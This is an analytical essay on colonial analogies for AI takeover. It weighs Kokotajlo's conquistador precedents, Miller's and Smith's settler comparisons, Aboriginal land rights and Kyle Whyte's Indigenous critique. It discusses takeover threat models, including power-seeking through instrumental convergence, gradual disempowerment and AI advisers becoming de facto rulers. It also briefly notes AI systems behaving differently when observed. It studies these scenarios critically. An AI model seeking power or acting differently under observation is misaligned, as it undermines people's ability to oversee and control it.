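# Indigenous perspectives on AI risk and objections to colonial analogies for AI takeover

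## What the colonial comparison says, and whom it describes

The colonial comparison, common in writing about the dangers of artificial intelligence, likens humanity facing powerful AI to a colonised people facing its colonisers. In its simplest form, the argument is that a stronger newcomer arrives where people already live, and those people lose control of what happens to them. AI is the newcomer, and humanity as a whole is the people who were there first.

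The economist James D. Miller makes the comparison in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in January 2026. Miller writes that British colonisation brought a society with stronger technology and organisation into lasting contact with small, dispersed Aboriginal communities. The settlers seized land, reshaped ecosystems and treated Aboriginal values and institutions as negligible. By analogy, he argues, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could gradually take over key resources and institutions, until human interests had as little political weight as those of Indigenous communities had in colonial empires.

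The American economics blogger Noah Smith makes a gloomier case in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), which compares living with AI to sleeping next to a tiger. A Chinese account of the essay, Huxiu's *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026) (roughly, "Facing a future of deep disempowerment"), reports that Smith regards the European settlement of North America as the best historical analogy for humanity's position. According to Huxiu, people who ask whether AI will take their jobs remind Smith of a Sioux tribesman in 1840 asking whether white settlers will take his buffalo. In the analogy, the settlers will take the buffalo, but that is a side issue because they are building a new civilisation and economy on the land where the buffalo live.

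### The peoples in the comparison

Indigenous peoples, such as the Sámi of northern Europe, are descended from those who lived in a territory before colonisation or before the present state existed, and they identify as distinct. Arctic Portal's *Indigenous Rights* adds strong ties to particular lands, and treats self-identification and recognition by the community as fundamental. A United Nations (2025) report on the recognition of Indigenous peoples found that misunderstanding of the term still hampers the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The General Assembly adopted the Declaration in 2007, and it sets minimum standards for protecting those rights.

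The United Nations estimates that 476 million Indigenous people live in 90 countries, around 6% of the world's population. *Indigenous Day celebrates ‘guardians of the environment’*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, reports 5,000 distinct cultures and about 200 groups who live in voluntary isolation in remote forests or are in the first stages of contact. For some people, then, contact with outsiders is a present danger as well as a historical one. No Indigenous scholar, advocate or tribal body that has written about AI speaks for all of these people.

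Colonisation also took more than one form. In Australian Book Review, the political scientist Sarah Maddison draws the usual distinction between settler and extractive colonies. In a settler colony, such as Australia, the newcomers set out to establish a new society on the territory they take. In an extractive colony, they exploit the inhabitants to obtain resources and may not settle permanently. British rule in India was extractive. Miller describes how the East India Company began as a trading firm, acquired an army, collected taxes and imposed laws, and governed large parts of the subcontinent long before the British state formally did.

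Writers on AI seldom say whether they mean extractive or settler colonialism, and the two imply different futures. An extractive coloniser needs the inhabitants, or at least their labour and taxes, and so has some reason to keep them alive and working. A settler wants the land, and the people on it are mostly in the way. If AI systems could eventually do all the work that humans do, the settler colony would seem the closer match, which fits Smith's choice of the Great Plains. If they kept depending on human labour for a long time, colonial India might be the better comparison.

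### Takeover, sudden or slow

An AI takeover is a future in which AI systems, rather than humans, hold decisive control over the world. It is one form of existential risk, which means the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The colonial comparison mostly concerns the loss of prospects. Smith acknowledges, in Huxiu's account, that Native Americans did not die out. Their numbers fell steeply, but millions live in North America five hundred years later. In Smith's telling, they lost collective agency, a people's ability to govern itself and shape its own future. Smith thinks the same outcome is very likely for humanity, with a worldwide network of AI agents deciding where most of the planet's resources go.

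Smith holds that Native peoples lost that ability for good, but they have their own views on this. The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte, for example, describes Indigenous peoples as already living in what their ancestors would have called a dystopia, which is different from having no future.

Most accounts of AI takeover used to describe a sudden event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes accounts of a slower takeover, cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and several others for the conventional picture, in which AI systems rapidly seize control. In the slower kind, called gradual disempowerment, humans lose control through many small handovers to AI. For example, a firm might replace its analysts because software is cheaper, a ministry might let a model draft its rules, and people might turn to machines for art and company. Each step makes sense to whoever takes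 it, but institutions that no longer depend on people have less and less reason to serve them, and the loss of control may become impossible to reverse.

Colonial history appeals to writers on AI partly because it includes both sudden and slow takeovers. Miller uses Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor Atahualpa as an example of a sudden takeover and the East India Company as an example of a slow one.

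### Why an AI would want control

European colonisers came for land, gold, trade and converts. A machine has no inborn interest in any of these, so anyone who casts AI as the coloniser must explain why it would seek control. The standard answer is that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and options and nobody can switch it off. A robot built to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so once it has been shut down. A capable system might therefore seek power as a means to its goal, without hostility to anyone. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims help with a wide range of final goals.

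Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), where power means the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Their theorems apply to agents that maximise a particular kind of reward over time. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney sought a more general account and asked what an observer could predict about an agent while knowing nothing about its final goals. Tarsney models the agent as moving through a tree of choices and chance events towards an outcome, always choosing the branch with the highest expected utility. The observer treats the agent's utility function as if it were drawn at random, with no outcome favoured and none ruled out.

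Such an agent values a branch by the best prospect it can still reach from there. If it can reach everything from branch A that it can reach from branch B, and more, then A is at least as good as B whatever the agent wants, because the best prospect from B is also available from A. To this extent the thesis is true. Often, though, each branch offers prospects that the other doesn't, and the better choice may then depend on the agent's goals. Tarsney proves that no measure of power which counts as a convergent goal can rank every pair of options. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which are the agents the colonial comparison describes.

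In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad disputes the inference that agents will pursue something because it would be useful to them. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, out of regard for other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs AI agents so indifferent to the consequences that they would permanently disempower humanity to gain more power. Thorstad finds the leading arguments for this inadequate, and adds that GPT-4o, when asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, refused for sound moral reasons. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence of what an agent with tools and a deadline would do. But the logical point does not depend on that answer, and it seems right that the usefulness of power is not enough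 to show that AI agents would seize it.

Colonisers had scruples too, which bears on this dispute, although neither side discusses it. Many who would not have robbed a bank in London or Seville took part in seizing whole countries, because their scruples applied only weakly, if at all, to the people whose land they were taking. This suggests that ordinary decency towards some people is a poor guarantee of restraint towards others, though it is not evidence about what AI systems will value.

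### How the analogy works

An argument by analogy takes something known about one case and infers it about another. The psychologist Dedre Gentner, in *Analogy* (2025), defines analogy as a similarity of relations. The parts of the two cases must stand in the same relations to each other, but they need not look alike. *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) compares an electric circuit to a plumbing system. The plumbing is the source, or familiar case, and the circuit is the target. Current moves through wire much as water moves through pipe, and since a narrower pipe carries less water, one might guess that a thinner wire carries less current.

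The colonial comparison likens humanity facing AI to a colonised people facing its colonisers. Its proponents claim that both cases involve a large gap in capability between the party that arrives and the party already there, and infer that humans, too, will lose control. This inference depends heavily on whether the gap caused the colonised people to lose control, or whether something else did that has no counterpart in AI. It is not weakened by the fact that an AI has little else in common with a British settler. Miller mentions that disease had weakened the Inca population before Pizarro struck, and that a civil war was under way.

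In Huxiu's account, Smith insists that the comparison is between whole systems, not the intelligence of individuals. Europeans had writing, companies, shipbuilding, advanced metallurgy and bureaucracies; Native Americans soon learned to use guns and horses but could not match the whole system through piecemeal changes. Miller likewise credits the British with better technology and organisation. But Miller's essay turns to Australia right after a passage on how humans outcompete animals that are "cognitively weaker", and a hasty reader could conclude that Aboriginal Australians belong somewhere on the same scale, which is false and unnecessary to the argument.

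The same history can also be used to assign the roles differently. In *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe* (2026), the columnist Ross Douthat compares AI to the newly found continent and people today to the Europeans of the early 1500s, who knew that something had been discovered but did not yet understand what it meant. This puts his readers in the position of explorers, whereas Smith's essay puts its readers in the position of people about to be dispossessed.

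### Four jobs for one comparison

Philosophers distinguish between using an analogy to suggest ideas and using it to justify a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes this distinction as real but not sharp. Writers on AI use the colonial comparison in both ways. More specifically, they use it to show that takeover is possible, to estimate how likely it is, to describe what life afterwards would be like, and to move the reader. Each purpose needs its own kind of evidence, and a version of the comparison that serves one purpose well may be useless for another.

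The claim that takeover is possible needs the least historical evidence. One well-documented case is enough, provided that whatever decided it could also be present with AI. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* uses the conquest of Mexico in this way. Colonial cases suit this purpose better than the rabbit and the tiger do, because the conquerors were no cleverer as individuals than the people they conquered. Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined* similarly claims that AI systems with roughly human abilities could still come to outnumber humans and command more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated. But the argument for AI risk requires more than showing that takeover is possible. Joe Carlsmith's version, as Thorstad sets it out, has six premises: (1) powerful AI agents become feasible to build; (2) people have strong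 incentives to build them; (3) agents with the intended goals are much harder to make than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use; (4) some of the latter seek power over humans; (5) this grows into the full disempowerment of humanity; and (6) that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Colonial precedents are relevant mainly to the last two premises and don't help in judging how hard it is to give a machine the right goals.

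To estimate how likely a takeover is, a writer needs a reference class, a set of comparable past cases in which one can count how often the outcome occurred. Zach Freitas-Groff collected candidates for such classes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) and conceded that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. A class drawn from colonial history would have to include the encounters in which the residents held out, struck a lasting bargain or absorbed the newcomers. Miller's catalogue pairs each feared failure with precedents in which serious harm did occur, so adding more such cases would not show how often harm was avoided. Vivid stories add to the problem. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt observes that stories are useful for conveying a risk but poor for forecasting it, because most are too specific to be probable and their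 chains of causes are too short and simple.

A description of life after takeover needs different evidence, about how people lived under colonial rule and what they kept as well as what they lost. "They survived but lost control" leaves out most of what hundreds of nations experienced over several centuries. Much of the best evidence is in the testimony and scholarship of the peoples concerned. The writer must also give some reason to think that AI would want from humans what the colonisers wanted from the colonised, which differed between settler and extractive colonies.

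A writer may legitimately aim to move readers, and succeeds if they come away more worried, and about the right thing, but that success is not evidence about AI. Smith's essay opens with a line attributed to Charlo, a nineteenth-century leader of the Bitterroot Salish in what is now Montana: "night enters our future with him." In Charlo's 1876 speech, "him" was the white man. In the essay it is AI, and "our" means everyone, including the descendants of the settlers Charlo was speaking about. Unlike Salish readers, people with no such history in their families have to imagine the loss to feel the force of the line. To Salish readers, the essay presents what happened to their own people as a preview of what might happen to everybody else.

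## The conquest of the Americas and Australia as a model of AI takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, wrote an early and unusually detailed version of the conquest argument in his February 2020 essay on Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso for AI Impacts. He was arguing against a view common among people who study AI, that one actor can take over the world only if it has more power than everyone else combined. On this view, an AI starting in a single laboratory, with little money and no army, would need almost magical technology before anyone had to worry about it. He later nicknamed this "the China argument": China is far more capable than any individual human and has not taken over the world, so an AI would have to surpass the most capable human by an even wider margin to do so.

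The essay offers three counterexamples from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. A little over two years later he held Tenochtitlan, the island capital of the Mexica (usually called the Aztecs). Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized a series of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes against opponents with more cannon.

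Luck or genius might explain one such conqueror, but Kokotajlo thinks that three from the same corner of Europe in the same generation need a common explanation, and offers two. The first is technology, which he considers important but not overwhelming. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and sailed away, even though they knew the country much better than Cortés did. The second is "strategic and diplomatic cunning", which he attributes to experience. The Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts around Africa for a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, while the people they attacked had never dealt with such invaders.

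Kokotajlo concludes that better software for drones, cyberattacks and persuasion could be enough for an AI to take over, without any new physical technology, if the AI were about as far ahead of its opponents as Cortés was of his. No AI has experience of taking over a country, but Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this. The conquests give little support to this suggestion, because on Kokotajlo's own account the conquistadors were not much cleverer than the people they defeated.

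In the essay, Kokotajlo acknowledges that he is not a historian and had read only Wikipedia articles on the three men, and he warns that one set of cases proves nothing about AI. He concludes only that a small force can "occasionally" conquer a large part of the world quickly.

Kokotajlo had never heard of Afonso before starting the essay, but guessed from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be similar stories from the same period, went looking and soon found one. The prediction succeeded in a sense, but a search for conquerors leaves out the people who tried and failed. When an audience member asked about failures in June 2020, Kokotajlo mentioned perhaps a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved (*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*). The failures of Pánfilo de Narváez and of Afonso himself are more telling. Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated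 on the Mexican coast in 1520, led about 300 men inland from the Florida coast in 1528, and only four reached Mexico. Afonso failed to take Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513. These cases belong in any reference class for AI takeover, though they don't refute the word "occasionally".

### The siege of Tenochtitlan

The conquest of Mexico came close to failing too. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and tried to rule through him. The city rose against the Spaniards while Cortés was at the coast fighting Narváez. According to the American Historical Association, he lost two-thirds of his men and most of his horses when he fled the city on the night of 30 June 1520, and needed months to rebuild his army with Native allies.

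The final assault began in May 1521. AI Impacts estimates that Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 Native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the attacking army, and the defenders outnumbered them by between 80 and 300 to one. With the allies included, the ratio ranged from nearly four to one against Cortés to five to two in his favour. At the midpoints of both estimates, the defending army was only about a third larger than his.

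These figures are rough. HistoryNet warns that the numbers for an earlier battle in the same war are approximations at best, because they come from conquistadors' exaggerated, self-serving accounts. Conquistadors who wanted a reward from the king had good reason to inflate the enemy's numbers and say little about their own allies.

Even with those allies, the siege was difficult. The American Historical Association's *The Reconquest of Mexico* describes victories late in the fighting after which the Mexica sacrificed fifty Spaniards and four horses and displayed the heads on a rack. Cortés tried a catapult, which failed, and repeatedly begged the defenders to surrender. Mexica accounts of the siege's end suggest that the ruler Cuauhtémoc surrendered after an omen, while Spanish accounts say that the Spaniards captured him.

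Ship technology mattered a good deal here, though the original essay mentions it only in passing. Cortés had 13 small warships on the lake around the city, against some 400 Mexica boats. After reading more about the war, Kokotajlo thought the warships might have been necessary for the victory. A Spanish shipwright directed their construction, but Tlaxcalan porters carried the timbers over the mountains to the lake, so even this advantage depended on Cortés's allies.

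### Did disease do the work?

The most persistent objection to the essay was that it neglected disease. Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI, argued that smallpox and other Old World infections had wrecked both empires before the Spanish beat them. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, and the struggle over the succession became the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. In Mexico, it destroyed the army's chain of command before the final siege. Barnett also pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, which he attributed to Africans' immunity to the same diseases.

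Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, a textbook exercise on why Cortés won, likewise treats viruses as at least as important as military technology. It quotes a Mexican who, shortly after the conquest, described the plague to a Spaniard as "striking everywhere in the city and killing a vast number of our people."

Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. In Mexico, it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and it arrived only after he had seized Moctezuma and allied with Tlaxcala. Kokotajlo also argued that even heavy losses to disease would make such a victory only slightly less surprising. If a small force with modest advantages appears to have beaten a society 10,000 times its size, but disease had already cut that society's strength by 90%, the force has still beaten the equivalent of a society 1,000 times its size.

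This assumes that strength falls in proportion to population, but Barnett thought it falls much faster, because a society that loses most of its people also loses its commanders, its harvests and much of its ability to act together. If a 90% loss of population meant a 99.9% loss of power, defeating a society 10,000 times larger would be like defeating one ten times larger, which horses and steel might largely explain. But Kokotajlo recalled that the first epidemic killed closer to half the population, and later ones killed more. The Black Death killed people on a similar scale in Europe, and Kokotajlo predicted, without having checked, that small bands of adventurers had not taken over European kingdoms as a result.

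Kokotajlo at first accepted part of the objection and limited the essay's conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". After reading three long history books, he withdrew this caveat in a later edit and said his original claims were correct.

A record of some of that reading supports a weaker verdict. Before starting William Prescott's nineteenth-century history of the two conquests, Kokotajlo published a list of predictions with a probability for each. Afterwards, Kokotajlo judged that without the disease Cortés would definitely have had more than a 10% chance of winning, and possibly more than 50%. That is enough to support "occasionally possible", but Cortés may still have been unlikely to win without the disease, which could then have made most of the difference.

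The essay had added cunning to technology as a factor. Kokotajlo had put a 65% chance on finding that the Mexica were at a diplomatic disadvantage, and he marked the result as unclear. The Mexica had very good intelligence about Cortés from the moment he entered their territory. Experience is a better explanation for the conquest of Peru. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Inca knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico.

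This dispute depends partly on whether Cortés was already governing Mexico through Moctezuma when the epidemic struck. The main source for the claim that he was is Cortés himself, who had sailed without permission and needed to persuade the king that he had won an empire. The historian Matthew Restall doubts that Moctezuma lost control so early. If Restall is right, Kokotajlo's best evidence from Mexico for a takeover without disease is much weaker.

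Technology may have played a larger part than the essay suggests. The military historian Bret Devereaux says Native American armies were thousands of years behind those of Old World farming societies in military technology, though often not in other technology. He thinks that horses, steel or disciplined formations could each have been decisive. Kokotajlo gave the Spaniards' equipment less weight, noting that many of them gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. I doubt battle reports alone can settle this, but it matters for AI. If Devereaux is right, the conquests show what a small force can do with a very large military advantage, and give less reason to fear an AI that is only somewhat ahead.

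### Allies with aims of their own

In the 2020 talk, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you." A would-be ruler has to become a Schelling point, the choice people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. The ruler can start small, since every victory brings in allies for the next battle. This explains the conquest better than a few hundred Spaniards overpowering millions of people does, and a takeover of this kind doesn't require a superweapon.

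It also gives Native people a much larger part in the story than most retellings do. In his introduction to *Si Sheppard*, an interview with the military historian, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) noted that Native people made up 99% of the conquistadors' forces. He then compared AI takeover to an "alien force" overcoming a long-established order through better technology and diplomatic cunning. But if 99% of the soldiers were Native, the Spanish "alien force" was a small part of what defeated Tenochtitlan.

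The Tlaxcalans were the most important of these allies. Tlaxcala was an independent state that the Mexica had surrounded but never conquered, although the AI Impacts essay describes it as a city thinking about rebelling against the Aztecs. According to HistoryNet, the Tlaxcalans sent out a small party to test Cortés's intentions, and he attacked it. They then drew his men into an ambush by a concealed force of about 3,000. Their leaders decided that the strangers would be more useful as allies only after more fighting, so Cortés's diplomacy alone did not win them over. When he came back from Tenochtitlan in the summer of 1520 with a third of his army, the Tlaxcalans could have destroyed his force, but they sheltered him instead.

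Mexica rule made this kind of alliance attractive. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire* describes an empire that collected tribute from its provinces instead of occupying them, which was cheap and kept the standing force small. When it needed a larger army, it recruited nearby city-states with gifts of plundered luxury goods. This arrangement had worked very well, but it left local rulers in place and able to change sides.

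Nahua people (speakers of Nahuatl, who included both the Mexica and the Tlaxcalans) fought on both sides of the war, so their accounts of it differ. SuperSummary's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest Chapter 3 Summary & Analysis*, a guide to Restall's book, cites a sixteenth-century Nahuatl song as evidence of the Indigenous allies' importance, which contrasts with Spanish accounts in which a few heroes defeat Indigenous multitudes. The guide adds that African auxiliaries also fought for the Spanish. The *Lienzo de Tlaxcala*, a painted history that Tlaxcala's leaders commissioned around 1552, shows Tlaxcalan warriors fighting beside the Spaniards as partners in the conquest. The Nahuatl account in the *Florentine Codex*, which Nahua scholars compiled with the friar Bernardino de Sahagún, describes the war largely from the side of the besieged Mexica.

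Cortés's allies had mixed fortunes after the conquest. Tlaxcala was rid of its main enemy, kept its own council and enjoyed a favoured status under Spanish rule. Neighbouring Huejotzingo, which had also joined Cortés, did worse. In 1560 its council wrote to the king of Spain, in Nahuatl, to complain that it faced a ruinous tribute even though it had helped the Spaniards willingly.

This complicates the colonial comparison, which treats humanity as one people facing one newcomer, but it may make the danger easier to picture. AI Impacts suggests a scenario in which humans with AI advisers defeat other humans, and the advisers end up as the real rulers. A government that relied on an AI to defeat a hated rival would be acting much as Tlaxcala did, and perhaps for equally good reasons. One large difference is that the Tlaxcalans knew they were dealing with a foreign power that had its own aims,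 and fought it before trusting it, while a government using an AI system may believe it is only using a tool.

### When a conquest is over

Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521, but the Spanish did not yet control everyday life in Mexico. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one participant pointed out that the Spanish at first did not speak the local languages, governed through Native elites, and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. In regions the Mexica had conquered, one empire replaced another. Direct control came much later. The Inca court at Vilcabamba held out until 1572, and the Itza Maya kept an independent kingdom in what is now Guatemala until 1697. The Mapuche, in the south of what is now Chile, drove the Spanish out of most of their country around 1600 and kept it until the 1880s.

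Another critic went further, arguing from this kind of history that Cortés and Pizarro had not conquered much at all. The critic said they had brought down two recent and unpopular empires with local help, and that people who call them conquerors are repeating their propaganda. Kokotajlo replied that what matters is when the residents lose their last realistic chance to expel the newcomers, not when the newcomers gain full control. By his reasoning, if that chance was gone by 1521, the residents had already lost, even if the worst consequences took a century to arrive.

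This is a good reply, and it applies to AI as well. People could keep their parliaments, firms and courts for decades after losing the ability to switch off the systems those institutions depended on. But it is hard to know when the chance to resist has gone. The Mapuche pushed the Spanish back long after the first conquests, and in 1541 a revolt in western Mexico, the Mixtón War, threatened Spanish rule so seriously that the viceroy marched against it with thousands of Native allies. Historians can argue about which defeat was decisive because they know what came afterwards, but people living through an AI takeover would have to judge without that knowledge.

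### Aboriginal Australia and political irrelevance

James Miller's January 2026 essay makes a stronger claim about permanence, that a more powerful newcomer usually locks in a system the original inhabitants cannot undo. The essay, which Miller calls an experiment in writing with extensive help from AI, covers thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong. Its only paragraph on British Australia, separate from the claim about permanence, uses the "small, dispersed Aboriginal communities" as the example of people who became politically irrelevant.

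Much of this is true of at least the first century of colonisation. British settlers took land without treaties, and settlers and police killed many of the people who resisted. Pemulwuy, a Bidjigal man, led raids on farms around Sydney from the early 1790s until colonists shot him in 1802. In the 1890s, Jandamarra, a Bunuba man, fought police and pastoralists in the Kimberley, in the far north-west, for about three years. Such resistance slowed settlement in some districts but did not stop it.

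Conquest did not leave Aboriginal Australians politically irrelevant. In 1963 Yolŋu leaders at Yirrkala, in the Northern Territory, sent petitions on painted bark to the federal parliament to protest against a mine on their land. They later sued and lost, but their defeat helped prompt a government inquiry into land rights. In 1966 Vincent Lingiari, a Gurindji man, led Aboriginal stockmen and their families off the Wave Hill cattle station in a strike that began over pay and conditions and became a demand for land. In 1976 parliament passed a land rights law for the Northern Territory, and Aboriginal people now hold about half of the territory's land under that law.

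The best-known reversal came in 1992, in a case that Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people brought over the island of Mer in the Torres Strait. The High Court of Australia held that their title to the land had survived annexation, and rejected the doctrine that the continent had legally belonged to nobody when the British arrived. The Meriam are Torres Strait Islanders, but the reasoning also applied to Aboriginal land on the mainland. Parliament set up a national system for native title claims the next year.

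These gains are limited. The court left British sovereignty intact. Freehold grants extinguish native title, and many successful claimants can hunt, fish and hold ceremonies on their country but cannot keep graziers or miners out. In 2023 about 60% of voters rejected a proposal for a permanent Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander body to advise parliament. Aboriginal peoples have not regained control of the continent, so Australia is still an example of a lasting loss of decisive power, though not of people whose interests stopped counting.

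Whether this should reassure anyone about AI depends on how the change came about. The stockmen had some leverage because the cattle stations needed their labour. The Meriam plaintiffs had a court willing to hear them and a legal tradition they could use against the government. Campaigners had voters to persuade, most of them descended from settlers or later migrants. Humans under AI rule might have nothing comparable, particularly if machines did all the work. The Mabo judgment also came 204 years after the British landed at Sydney. By then, settlers had taken most of the best land, and many of the people who lost it had died without redress.

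### Could Native action have changed the outcome?

In a 2026 exchange on LessWrong, a commenter said that a writer's criticism of fear-based approaches to AI was like telling Native Americans that the problem was their fear of the European settlers. In a second essay, the writer agreed that ignoring a danger does not make it go away, and listed several that deserved attention, including biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and the gradual disempowerment of humans through automation. But the writer rejected the analogy as defeatist, and argued that it presents humanity as the doomed party in an encounter it did not choose, when humans are building AI and can still steer it.

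The strongest part of this answer is that people build AI systems. Developers can test a system before releasing it, retrain it, or decline to build it at all. The people of Tenochtitlan had no comparable control over Cortés, and a reader who took the comparison literally could easily overlook this difference.

However, "humans" covers many different people. A few companies and governments make most of the important decisions about advanced AI, while nearly everyone else did not choose its arrival and has little power to direct it. The writer's own account of gradual disempowerment adds to the problem, because in it each company and government automates to keep up with its competitors and no one intends the result. Humans do build these systems, but it does not follow that they collectively control where the systems lead.

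The writer answers, wrongly, that no response by Native peoples could have changed the outcome, since the colonisers were already committed to eliminating them. This seems meant to spare Native peoples blame for what colonisers did to them, which is fair, but colonisers did not all want the same thing. The Spanish in Mexico wanted tribute and labour, and fur traders in North America wanted partners who would bring them pelts. Some colonists did set out to destroy Native communities, and often did so, but their plans depended on how much power those communities had.

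Native decisions also changed what happened, sometimes a great deal. If Tlaxcala had turned on Cortés in 1520, his expedition would probably have ended there. A later expedition might have succeeded, but it would have faced opponents who had already beaten one. The Mapuche were still independent more than three centuries after the fall of the Inca. Different choices led to very different lives for the people who made them and for many generations of their descendants, even if no choice could have kept every coloniser out of the Americas for good.

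Fear did not always lead to despair, either. In the early nineteenth century, the Shawnee leader Tecumseh warned that the United States would take Native land piece by piece, and with this warning he built an alliance of many nations against further land sales. The alliance failed after he died in battle in 1813, but people who thought the outcome was settled are unlikely to have joined it. Despite the reply, the commenter is therefore still right on the narrower point that calling fear unhelpful does not show that the danger is small.

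Kokotajlo drew a hopeful lesson from the conquests. He thinks the Aztecs would probably have crushed Cortés, and many much larger invasions after him, if they had been able to watch Spain and its Caribbean colonies unseen for twenty years before he arrived. They would also have needed to agree with their rival Tlaxcala about what they had seen. People today can watch AI systems that are still fairly weak, although these systems change quickly and sometimes behave differently when observed.

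## Kyle Whyte's argument that Indigenous peoples already live in their ancestors' dystopia

Kokotajlo drew his lesson for people who still have time to watch a newcomer and prepare, whereas the philosopher Kyle Whyte writes about people who ran out of that time long ago. Whyte, who teaches environmental justice at the University of Michigan, is an enrolled member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, according to a CV from the university (2026). In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), he objects to stories that present climate change as a coming apocalypse. (The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period in which human activity has come to dominate the planet.) The article does not mention AI, so any conclusion about AI needs a separate argument.

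Whyte calls the essay speculative and does not number its steps, but they run roughly as follows.

1. What many people dread about climate change is a set of losses: collapsing ecosystems, vanished species, economic crashes, forced relocation and the disintegration of cultures.
2. Colonialism has already inflicted losses of these kinds on many Indigenous peoples.
3. It also took away much of their power to govern themselves, so their ancestors, if they could see the present, would regard it as a dystopia.
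4. These peoples are therefore already living through a catastrophe, and meet climate change as its latest stage.
5. A story in which a stable world is about to tip into crisis has no room for people in that position, or for colonialism's part in bringing the crisis about.

Conclusion: apocalyptic stories about the climate can erase Indigenous peoples and their understanding of what is happening.

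Climate change is still serious. Whyte quotes the Inuit leader Sheila Watt-Cloutier, who calls it "yet another rapid assault on our way of life." She objects to the speed of the change as well as its history. Inuit were still coming to terms with earlier upheavals when the ice began to disappear.

### Relocation, extinction and self-rule

The second step depends on two comparisons. One comes from the Potawatomi botanist Robin Kimmerer, who often tells how the United States removed Potawatomi people from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma in the nineteenth century. They had to adapt at once to a different climate and to plants and animals they did not know. Kimmerer describes global warming as forced adaptation "once again". People who live by gathering and planting face much the same disruption whether their climate changes or a government relocates them.

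The other comparison is about species. Whyte reports many conversations with Preston Hardison, a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes in Washington State, about peoples who lose access to a plant or animal that matters to them. Hardison and Whyte hold that, for those peoples, the loss is comparable to extinction. The species may be thriving two hundred miles away, but nobody in the community can harvest it, hold ceremonies around it or teach children its habits.

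This is persuasive as a description of the loss, but Whyte's own example of the Menominee, in Wisconsin, shows a limit of the comparison. Colonisation destroyed the habitat of the sturgeon, a fish at the centre of Menominee ceremonies. Tribal members later campaigned successfully to bring it back, which was possible because sturgeon had survived elsewhere. No tribe can restock the passenger pigeon, which once nested in the same region in enormous flocks but went extinct in 1914.

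The third step concerns collective agency. Whyte writes that Anishinaabe peoples, who include the Potawatomi, Ojibwe and Odawa, traditionally governed themselves through a seasonal round. Authority passed between clans, villages, bands and other bodies during the year, so that institutions changed with the ecosystems people depended on. Whyte thinks the ancestors who first dealt with the United States would have been astonished by settlers who assumed they owned the land, saw no need to form ties of kinship with the people on it and dismissed women as leaders. Today, he writes, Anishinaabe people have poorer health, less wealth and less political representation than their neighbours, and less capacity to protect their environment. In his view, their ancestors would have seen this as a dystopian tale about societies with "dramatically curtailed collective agency."

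Whyte's argument rests less on the ancestors' horror than on the reason for it, which is that their descendants no longer decide most of what happens to them. Most people's ancestors might be appalled by the present. A medieval abbot, for example, would presumably see modern secular Europe as a disaster, but few Europeans would conclude that they live in a dystopia. Europeans largely made that change themselves, whereas another state imposed most of the changes Whyte describes.

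Whyte adds that the same present would have delighted French, British and American colonists, who for centuries could not dominate the Anishinaabe and their allies and had to bargain with them. A Great Lakes region where they could do business without facing Native resistance or Native law would have sounded like a fantasy to them, and many of their descendants now live in it without noticing.

"Curtailed" is also weaker than "lost", and here Whyte's account conflicts with Noah Smith's claim that Native peoples lost their collective agency for good. Whyte reports that colonisation cut Menominee territory from 10 million acres to a reservation about a fiftieth of that size, and that in the twentieth century the United States ended its government-to-government relationship with the tribe. Menominee leaders, among them Ada Deer, won that relationship back in 1973. Throughout, the tribe has run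 a timber business that harvests its forest without exhausting it. The Menominee have far less independence than they once had, but their actions show that they still govern themselves to some degree.

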